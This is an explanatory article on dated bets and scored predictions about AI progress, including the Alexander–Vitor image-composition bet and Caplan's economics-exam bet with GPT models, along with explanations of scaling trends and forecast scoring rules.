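# Public bets and scored predictions between AI trend extrapolators and skeptics

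## The two camps and how a prediction is scored

Since about 2022, people who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have made competing predictions with set dates, sometimes for money and sometimes only for reputation. Trend extrapolators forecast what AI systems will be able to do by continuing measured curves of computing power, test scores or the length of task a system can finish. Skeptics doubt that the curves will continue or that they measure anything that matters. The predictions cover exam scores, mathematics competitions, image generation and economic growth, and many of those dates have now passed.

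### Scaling and benchmarks

Trend extrapolation in AI began with scaling: making a model better by giving it more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three quantities. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the law for compute is

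L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, A is a positive constant and α is the rate of return. On logarithmic axes the excess over the floor follows a nearly straight line, which anyone with a ruler can extend. The line is also shallow. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would leave 79% of the excess loss in place, and halving it would take about a thousand times the compute (2^10 = 1,024).

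A lower loss does not correspond to any particular thing a model can do, so researchers measure ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which they score one model after another. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near the top of its range. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fits all the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores. Epoch found that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models arrived (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

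The most widely shared curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave AI systems the same tasks. They fitted a curve of each system's success rate against the human time and used it to estimate the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, which they called the 50% time horizon. This horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

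In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave the usual argument for expecting past AI trends to continue. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and failed many reasoning questions, while GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and failed fewer. Alexander said that people had spent ten years expecting larger models to stop bringing improvements, but the improvements had continued. He did not treat this as proof, and put the chance that scale alone would lead to humanlike reasoning near 50%. Still, he placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed to know where the trend would stop.

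### Why skeptics distrust the curves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose 2022 essay described deep learning as "hitting a wall", argues from the models' failures. With a collaborator, he put everyday reasoning questions to successive GPT models and published the absurd answers. Marcus granted that each model answered more questions correctly than the last, but held that the gains came from matching longer sequences of words and that the models still had no working model of the world. Alexander disputed that conclusion. He gave the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%, and observed that nobody takes a child's mistakes as a sign that she lacks an ability adults have. They disagree about whether such errors show that a model is missing a component that scaling can't supply, or that it has a weak version of an ability that grows with size.

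Other skeptics object to the tests. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that claims about a system's "capabilities" extrapolate from its performance on specific, finite sets of questions, and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its answers. She adds that testers may be reading "reasoning" into a program that models which words tend to follow which. No further benchmark result could answer this objection, so it is hard to turn into a bet.

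Critics have made more specific complaints about the METR curve. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, noted that no model in the 2025 data succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, the half closest to real work. Engineers who knew a codebase also finished its tasks 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times set METR's scale, so a "five-hour" task may take an expert one hour. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope is therefore more certain than the level, and a prediction that some model will reach a 24-hour horizon by a given date depends on the level.

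Even the slope of a trend line needs careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. He found almost no added difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis argues more generally, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. On this view, the gentle straight line of the Epoch index and the steep exponential of the METR chart show essentially the same trend with the vertical axis scaled differently. A bet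 that "progress will slow down" is therefore undefined until the parties specify the axis.

It is also unclear how far results on checkable tasks carry over to work where nobody can quickly verify success. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some skeptics go further, such as Newport (2026), who argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that AI far beyond human control is many technical innovations away and that scaling language models "won't be nearly enough".

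### Two epistemic cultures

The camps also differ in their epistemic culture, the shared habits a group uses to decide what counts as evidence and how to test a claim. Many trend extrapolators belong to the AI safety community, which works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, or read its forums. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, lists forecasting as one of four core sites of that community's culture, along with online community-building, research and prize competitions. Members state their beliefs as percentages, offer odds to people who disagree, and publicly track how their predictions turn out. They developed these habits largely outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

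Skeptics are more often linguists, cognitive scientists or computer scientists. They point to a model's error, or ask what "understanding" could mean for a program that predicts text. They tend to distrust numbers attached to opinions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defending probabilities partly because they let readers track who forecasts well. Both have a point, but about different kinds of question. Hundreds of questions like whether a model will pass a named exam by December already have answers, so forecasters can build a track record on them, which nobody can do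 for human extinction.

The two camps talk past each other. In the comments on Witkin's essay, which concludes that the METR graph "cannot be saved", one reader rejected that framing and asked critics to write down concrete predictions of how far the graph's results would and would not generalize. Marcus did offer to bet Alexander that, given a day with the then-unreleased GPT-4, he and his collaborator would still find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. The bet would not have resolved their disagreement, because Marcus took such failures as a sign of a dead end, while Alexander considered them normal for an improving technology.

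The two camps overlap. Lewis published his doubts about the charts on a forum where forecasters gather, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the extrapolated curves with other curves. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam reports that time horizons projected from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times the task lengths measured in those companies' own work, at an 80% success rate. Many of the bets were also between people who both used trends but disagreed about which one to extend, or how far.

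### The case for betting

The custom of settling arguments with money came to this debate from economists. Tabarrok (2012) argued in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* that speakers who may lose money have a reason to drop vague or insincere claims. He added in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that betting also changes what people believe, since it makes them think harder before speaking. Bryan Caplan went furthest, writing in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) that "people who don't bet are knaves".

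Few others go that far, and there are good objections. The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. Noah Smith argues in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* that a bet can be insurance. An illustrator who expects image generators to stall might still bet on their success, because the winnings would arrive just when commissions dried up. Tabarrok answered that few bets offset a risk the bettor already faces so neatly. Other people dislike gambling, so a refusal to bet is weak evidence of insincerity. Caplan concedes in *What a Bet Shows*, on Bet On It, that a single win proves little, and he rests the case on long records such as his own, which then stood at 14 wins in 14 bets.

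### Odds, scores and calibration

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that some AI system will pass a certain exam by next December, and Bob thinks the chance is 30%. They agree that Ann will pay Bob $150 if no system passes, and Bob will pay Ann $100 if one does. If p is the probability of a pass, Ann's average gain is 100p − 150(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above 150/(150 + 100), or 60%.

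That figure is the implied probability of Ann's side of the bet, which is the amount she risks divided by the total at stake. Bob's side is worth taking only if p is below 60%. Ann's estimate of p gives her an average gain of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = $75, and Bob's estimate gives him 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75. Both would expect to gain at any implied probability between 30% and 90%.

A system passes the exam and Ann collects her $100. She would have collected the same sum had she believed 61% or 99%, so the payment reflects only which side of 60% each of them stood on. To grade the probabilities themselves, forecasters use scoring rules. The commonest is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier: the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Bob (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is better,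 and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and more negative scores are worse.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, it does not |
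|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (Ann) | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 30% (Bob) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Under both the Brier and log rules, an honest forecast has the best expected score. If Bob believes 30% but announces 10% to look bold, his expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. The rules differ in how they penalize extreme confidence. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happened gets a Brier score of 1, which is bad but recoverable, and a log score of minus infinity.

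The difference between two forecasters' log scores also measures how strongly a result favors one over the other. Ann gave the outcome three times the probability that Bob did, so their log scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now favor Ann by 3 to 1, a modest lead. Five such results in a row would raise the odds to 243 to 1 if the questions were independent, but questions about AI often are not, because one new model can settle several at once.

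A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 70% has more than a 90% chance of seeing anywhere from five to nine come true. Calibration also doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a hundred events happen, someone who said 50% every time is calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.25. Someone who said 90% for fifty of the events and 10% for the rest, and was right nine times in ten, is equally calibrated but averages 0.09.

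### Four instruments

The two camps have used four methods to test their predictions. The simplest is a bet, in which two named people agree on terms and odds. Its weakness, as just described, is that it gives little information, because the only result is one payment from one person to the other.

In a crowd forecast, many people give probabilities for the same question on a site such as Metaculus or Manifold, which combines them into one figure that changes as news arrives. In a tournament, organizers ask chosen groups a fixed list of questions and score everyone by the same rule to compare the groups. The best-known tournament on AI compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting across many subjects. Both groups underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

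The fourth instrument is the published list, in which one person makes predictions publicly so they can be scored later. After declining Marcus's bet, Alexander wrote a list of five. He gave a 97% chance that a deep-learning language model would arrive before 2030 that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the best of 2022, and a 66% chance that one would arrive by then that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The other three predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Alexander gave a 90% chance that AGI would be a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% that it would also do without the hand-built symbolic components Marcus favors, and 40% that it would need no further paradigm shift. Because every item has a probability, the list can be scored in a way that an essay can't. But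 the first item depends on Marcus's admission, the second depends on what counts as embarrassing, and the three about AGI have no date.

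## Writing terms that can be judged: the image-generation bet

In June 2022 Alexander also made a bet with Vitor, a reader who commented on his blog, about whether image generators would learn to compose scenes as described. Judging it depended far less on what an opponent would admit than judging his list of five predictions did. The bet ran for three years, and nearly every clause in it caused difficulty.

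### From "understanding" to five pictures

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that draws a picture from a written description, or prompt. It drew well but was bad at compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the relations the prompt describes. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got spheres, cubes and the right colors in the wrong arrangements. When he asked for a stained-glass woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven.

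Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this within a few months. Vitor thought the failure was fundamental, because such scenes required an internal model of the world. He considered truly solving the problem "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a full artificial intelligence. He offered to bet and invited suggestions for a test.

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that he accepted the bet because larger models had kept fixing the failures critics pointed out. He expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3, much bigger but otherwise about the same, that would solve all of DALL-E 2's problems. Neither man could observe "understanding", so they bet on pictures that Vitor thought a program without understanding could not produce.

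Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would run five prompts on the best image generator either of them could reach, with Alexander choosing which one that was:

1. stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
2. oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
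4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each of five prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three successes to win. The loser would pay $100, which implied a 50% probability for each side. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose work on scaling Alexander had recommended to his readers, would settle any disagreement about the pictures.

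Each prompt contains something that pictures rarely show. People wear lipstick and foxes don't, so a program that arranges the prompt's words in the most likely way will put the lipstick on the astronaut, as DALL-E 2 did. Because both men agreed on the prompts in advance, Alexander could not later choose scenes that a new model drew well, and Vitor could not invent harder ones each time the models improved. The drawback was that, for three years, anyone training a model could read the prompts.

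The test was lenient because it allowed ten tries per prompt, so Alexander needed only three good images out of fifty, each for a different prompt. If the prompts were equally hard and a generator got any single image right 20% of the time, it would have a 6% chance of passing at least three prompts with one image each. With ten images each, the chance would be 99%. Even a generator that succeeded once in fifteen images would have an even chance. The terms therefore tested whether a model could produce the scene at all, which is much easier than producing it reliably. That suited a dispute with Vitor, who thought the problem needed full AI, though he later called the prompts "a bit too easy".

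### Victory declared too soon

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Google had not released its Imagen model to the public, but Google staff ran the prompts for him. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes. Another Google model, Parti, got two prompts right within ten tries each. It got a third right on its eleventh image, which counted as a failure under the bet's terms.

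Imagen would not draw people, a case the terms did not cover, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He then accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, because he thought the substitution had made farmers harder to draw. Vitor wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that he had never agreed to the robots and that Alexander had not contacted him before announcing the result. Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over.

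Other readers thought the pictures didn't pass. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI systems, showed the images to his raters. Some of them first had to guess the prompt from the picture alone. Nobody who saw the fox mentioned lipstick, and nobody who saw the robot with the basketball mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. This is a useful check because a grader who has read the prompt looks for the lipstick and may find it. Alexander had credited Imagen with at least realizing that the lipstick belonged on the fox.

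Ten raters then judged each image against its prompt. Nine approved the best cat image. They split five to five on the best llama image, because some thought the globe at the llama's rear was not a bell, or that the robot was holding it. Most of the basketballs looked orange to them. Surge AI counted one success out of five, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

Alexander agreed to wait until June 2025, which restored the rule against stopping early. Without that rule, he could have ended the bet as soon as a model passed, while Vitor had no way to win before the deadline. If each new model has a 20% chance of passing through luck or generous grading, someone who tests five models and stops at the first pass will win 67% of the time. Fixing one date and one model removes those extra chances. Alexander later conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he thought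 had got some prompts right by coincidence.

### What forecasters expected for 2023

The dispute also made Chen the judge of whether any model would win the bet by the end of 2023. The combined forecast of 85 people on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%. On Manifold, where people trade in play money, the price was 71% in February 2023 and 62% in early January 2024, while traders waited for Chen's verdict.

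*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reports how five raters graded fifty images from each of these two leading generators. None of Midjourney's images passed. DALL-E 3 succeeded on nine of its ten cats and two of its ten farmers, but failed every time on the raven, the llama and the fox. It therefore passed two of the five prompts, and the question resolved "no". Alexander had said in 2022 that DALL-E 3 would solve all of these problems. The Brier score was 0.81 for the Metaculus forecast and 0.38 for Manifold's last price, both worse than a constant 50% forecast would have scored.

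The forecasters were nearly right, because two of the fox pictures came close to passing. Chen showed both to people who did not know the prompt. They described one as a fox in red lipstick floating beside an astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they saw a cherry or a tongue at its mouth. A more forgiving grader could have passed either picture, and a third success would have changed the answer to "yes".

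The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had bet against a win in 2023. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, he summed up the reason as "Always know your judge." Chen's 2022 review had led him to think that a picture would pass only if someone who hadn't seen the prompt could work it out from the picture, which is harder than matching a known prompt. The 62% price fits this account. By then the year was over and traders could run the prompts themselves, so much of their remaining doubt must have been about how Chen would judge.

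One miss on a 90% forecast is weak evidence of poor calibration. The question was one of fifty in a contest, and Metaculus placed in the 99.5th percentile of entrants across all fifty, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

### A bell, a ball and the final count

In December 2024 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave Google's newer model four out of five. Alexander, grading Imagen 3 pictures from the same month, gave it three. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer and let the bet continue.

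On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander judged that it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because a yellow tint over the whole picture changed how its color looked. Vitor conceded.

| Model and date | Graded by | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Ball | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, 2022 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
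| Imagen, 2022 | Surge AI | no | yes | split | no | no | 1 |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Chen | no | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander, Gwern | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

In 2022 Alexander and the raters disagreed about the llama and farmer pictures, and those two prompts decided whether he had won. The standard, "correct in every particular", left open how near the tail a bell must hang and where orange turns into red. The ball was an especially poor choice because real basketballs are already reddish orange. The bettors could have avoided both arguments by requiring that a majority of raters who had not seen the prompt describe the ball as red and the bell as hanging from the tail.

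The final round had no such raters, and the judge was sympathetic to Alexander's general view of scaling. This mattered little because the margin was wide. One reader still saw an orange ball, and another complained that the lead lines in the stained glass did not join up, but GPT-4o would still have three successful pictures if both of those failed.

Both men had misjudged the timing. Alexander expected a fix in a few months, but it took almost three years. Vitor wrote afterwards that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. The earliest claim of a pass after Chen's test was made in September 2024, which supports him. Vitor also objected to how Alexander had treated him, and Alexander apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* for changing the terms and announcing results without consulting him.

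### What the win showed

Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". He took the result as support for his larger thesis that "real understanding" is pattern-matching at a greater depth. Marcus accepted the result but rejected the inference. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he called it a "motte and bailey", in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for an ambitious one. He argued that five successes don't show a general ability, especially on prompts that had been public for three years, since developers can add training data for any known failure. He had made a similar point in 2022 in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he wrote that the question was whether the general kind of failure persisted, whatever happened to particular test sentences.

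Marcus also tried new prompts on GPT-4o. One described five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour.

Alexander replied that his post had already dealt with most of this. He had given GPT-4o a harder prompt, for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder carrying a key, and a newspaper with a headline about Alexander winning the bet. The model did not get it quite right. He compared it to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, and expected improvement when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted he could not prove this. He answered the charge that the prompts had leaked into the training data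 by saying that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of the same difficulty.

The evidence favors Alexander on leakage. A reader who suspected leakage suggested a prompt for a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Marcus reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander overstated his case when he said that only AI systems had ever made pictures for the five prompts, because Surge AI had published its raters' drawings of the robot farmer in 2022. But a few drawings for one prompt could hardly explain success on all five, or on scenes nobody had published.

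Marcus is right that the bet did not show mastery. Full compositionality means being able to combine any parts in any stated relation, and GPT-4o failed when a prompt contained many parts. The cause is less clear. Alexander's memory explanation predicts trouble with long prompts, but several of his readers found that image generators drew clocks with the hands at about ten past ten whatever time they specified. A clock is a single object, so memory can't be the difficulty there. These errors look more like a tendency to draw the most common picture, which would also explain orange basketballs. Marcus's stage prompt combines the two problems because it has five characters, most with an unusual number of parts.

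It also matters whether such an error comes from reading the prompt or from drawing the picture. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Marcus found that Imagen could draw a horse riding an astronaut only when the user worded the request in just the right way, so he located the fault in the connection between language and image. One of Alexander's readers argued that GPT-4o's fault was instead in the drawing. When the reader had it write code for a diagram of a watch instead of painting one, the hands were still wrong, but they did not go to ten past ten. That suggests the model had registered the requested time but could not draw it.

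Particular failures have continued to disappear. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that in July 2025 ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with no bridge, after failing all three times the previous November. It still drew a coffee cup full of holes that held its coffee, though that mistake is more about physics than about combining parts. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This is one picture he chose to share, but it includes the scene Marcus had used to show what Imagen could not understand.

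The bet did not specify how the models had to improve, so its outcome cannot show whether scale was enough. Some readers attributed GPT-4o's jump to a design change. As they understood it, the language model now produced the image itself, while older systems passed a prompt to a separate generator. If they are right, Vitor had a point that more was needed than a larger version of the same system, though what was needed was far less than full AI.

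Marcus ended his reply with a new prediction, that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Nobody could score it as written, because "easy" has no definition and the person searching for failures would choose the prompts after seeing the model. The bettors could write a list of objects and relations now, draw prompts from it at random on the closing date, and add elements one at a time until the model fails. Raters who had not seen the prompts would describe the pictures, and human artists would attempt the same scenes for comparison. This would measure how success falls as scenes grow more complicated, which five prompts with a pass mark of three could not do.

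## Bets on exams and benchmark thresholds

An exam has a marking scheme and a pass mark, so a bet on an exam score should leave less to argue about than a bet on whether an AI-generated image shows a bell on a llama's tail. In 2022 and 2023, several people who disagreed about AI bet on scores for that reason. They then argued instead about who had chosen the test and whether the AI had already seen the answers.

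### Caplan's midterms

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Alex Tabarrok told Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University known for betting on his predictions, that AI could already beat most of their students. Caplan guessed that it would earn a C−, the grade he gives to students who repeat slogans without understanding them. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he reported that ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100 on his 2022 labor economics exam. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts had been sharing only the best output.

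Caplan judged ChatGPT by the level of its score, a D, but Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, drew the opposite lesson from how fast scores had risen. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier, the best programs could rarely give a coherent answer to an exam question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared ChatGPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten.

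Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* in January 2023. By January 30, 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. The stake is $500 a side, and Barnett paid his in advance. If he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may swap that exam for the next most recent one.

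The AI gets one attempt at each exam, so these terms test reliability, unlike the image bet, which allowed ten tries per prompt. If the exams were independent, an AI with a 70% chance of an A on each would win the bet only 42% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would win 89% of the time. Using the six most recent midterms also means that nobody in 2023 could train a model on them. Caplan grades the exams himself while he has money on the result, which is a weakness, though his appeal judge had already said that AI could beat most students.

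### The base-rate argument

Caplan's case against the AI relied on a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it.

One of Caplan's readers objected that a person who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that changes the world. That is true, but being right 95% of the time is very profitable when betting at even odds. The problem was the class of past cases Caplan chose. He was betting on whether a program that scored 31 could score 60, his cutoff for an A, within six years. The relevant cases were earlier language models, and each generation had done better than the last.

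After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same midterm. It scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. That forecast gave Barnett about an 11% chance of winning, since an AI with a 50% chance of an A on each exam gets at least five A's out of six with probability 7/64. After seeing GPT-4's answers, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, almost exactly reversing the odds.

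GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT on all eight questions. The score rose from 6 points out of 20 to 17 on a question about the effect of inflation on the minimum wage, and from 7 to 15 on a problem about trade between American and Mexican workers. GPT-4 still failed a question about licensing car mechanics, where it missed that wages must rise if supply falls and demand does not.

Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to imitate Caplan's strict grading, and gave GPT-4 a 66. The model's answers differed between the two runs. It called a statement about student loans false in Caplan's run, earning 4 points out of 10, and true in Barnett's, earning 10. On the minimum wage question, Caplan gave 17 points and Barnett gave 8. Both totals were above 60, though Barnett's not by much, and he said he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

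### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Caplan had posted the midterm online in January with his own answer key, and he first thought GPT-4 had trained on the post. Knowledgeable friends told him that the model had no new training data.

Caplan checked by giving GPT-4 the midterm for a course he was teaching for the first time, which had no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. One question described a pandemic policy that would save 800,000 years of life but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year, and asked above what population the harm would outweigh the benefit. GPT-4 set up the inequality, answered 80 million and got full marks.

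The new exam ruled out memorized answers, but GPT-4 could still draw on training data about the topics. One question was about a Caplan essay on unpaid internships that may well have been in that data. This advantage was fair, since the students were supposed to have learned the material too.

Caplan's grading was also open to criticism. He took five points off GPT-4's answer about universal basic income, partly because it did not say that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. A reader complained that he was deducting points for disagreement with his politics. Such a bias would have lowered GPT-4's grade and helped Caplan win the bet, so the A he gave is more convincing than Barnett's.

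In April 2023 an interviewer for The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* told Caplan that an AI had earned A's on five of his six exams, though Caplan had published results for only two. Caplan agreed that he would probably lose and said he was hoping to get lucky. That summer, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, he wrote that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". He has not formally conceded and has little financial reason to, because he already holds Barnett's money and, as he has remarked, inflation keeps reducing the real value of what he would have to repay.

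Caplan's public record has therefore been slower to change than his beliefs. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) opened a year after the GPT-4 results and credited him with more than 20 public bets and no losses.

### Landsburg's exam

Another economist, Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester, tested the same two models and got very different results. *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), posted on his blog The Big Questions in early April, reported that ChatGPT had scored zero on his undergraduate exam. Readers suggested trying the newer model, and Landsburg gave it 4 points out of 90 (*GPT-4 Fails Economics*, 2023).

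| Exam | Grader | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor economics midterm | Caplan | 31/100 | 73/100 |
| Labor economics midterm | Barnett | – | 66/100 |
| New public policy midterm | Caplan | – | 74/90 |
| Nine questions from final exams | Landsburg | 0/90 | 4/90 |

Landsburg writes questions in which the familiar textbook phrase leads to the wrong answer. In one, a monopolist sells apples, competing firms sell pears, and the two fruits sell for the same price. A shopper who likes both equally wants to do the most good for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear because monopolies are inefficient. The right answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than the fruit costs to produce, so at equal prices the apple must have used fewer resources.

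In another question, the government hands out free coffee to 100 people waiting to buy raspberries. Each cup costs $1 to provide, and the people in line value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 multiplied the 25-cent difference by 100 and gave the social cost as $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee attracts more people until the longer wait cancels out the benefit.

Caplan's questions more often required students to explain a known argument. GPT-4 got full marks on one about a passage by Landsburg on immigration. Within a few weeks, the same model earned the top grade in one economist's class and almost no points on another's exam. A bet on "passing an undergraduate economics exam" could have been won or lost depending on which professor's exam was used.

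The grading standards also differed. Caplan gave GPT-4 3 points out of 10 for its wrong answer about the mechanics. Landsburg gave no credit for a correct profit calculation, because he expected students to be able to do that before taking his course. Caplan also published the cutoffs for each letter grade, whereas Landsburg did not say how his students had scored on the nine questions, so readers cannot tell what grade 4 out of 90 would have earned.

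Landsburg's answer key also had errors. One problem was about how many of a town's 20 families would leave if its grocery stores merged into a monopoly, and the key's answer was four. He had accidentally left out the condition that the monopoly ignores its effect on the town's population, and he later corrected the monopoly price. With the condition restored and the corrected price of $7.50, each family loses about $45 a month in benefit from its groceries. No family was willing to pay more than $25 a month in rent to live there, so all 20 would leave. GPT-4 still deserved its zero, because its answer had the monopoly selling at cost. A bet settled by an exam like this would need someone to check the key first.

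Landsburg's questions and answers have been public since 2023, so a newer model that does well on them may have memorized them. A fair retest needs new questions of the same kind. Tyler Cowen challenged people to stump o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On Econlib, an economist responded by giving an AI a supply-and-demand problem and a series of hints. The AI eventually described a market in balance even though buyers wanted less and sellers offered more. The economist acknowledged that it may have been the wrong AI, so the failure may not apply to o1.

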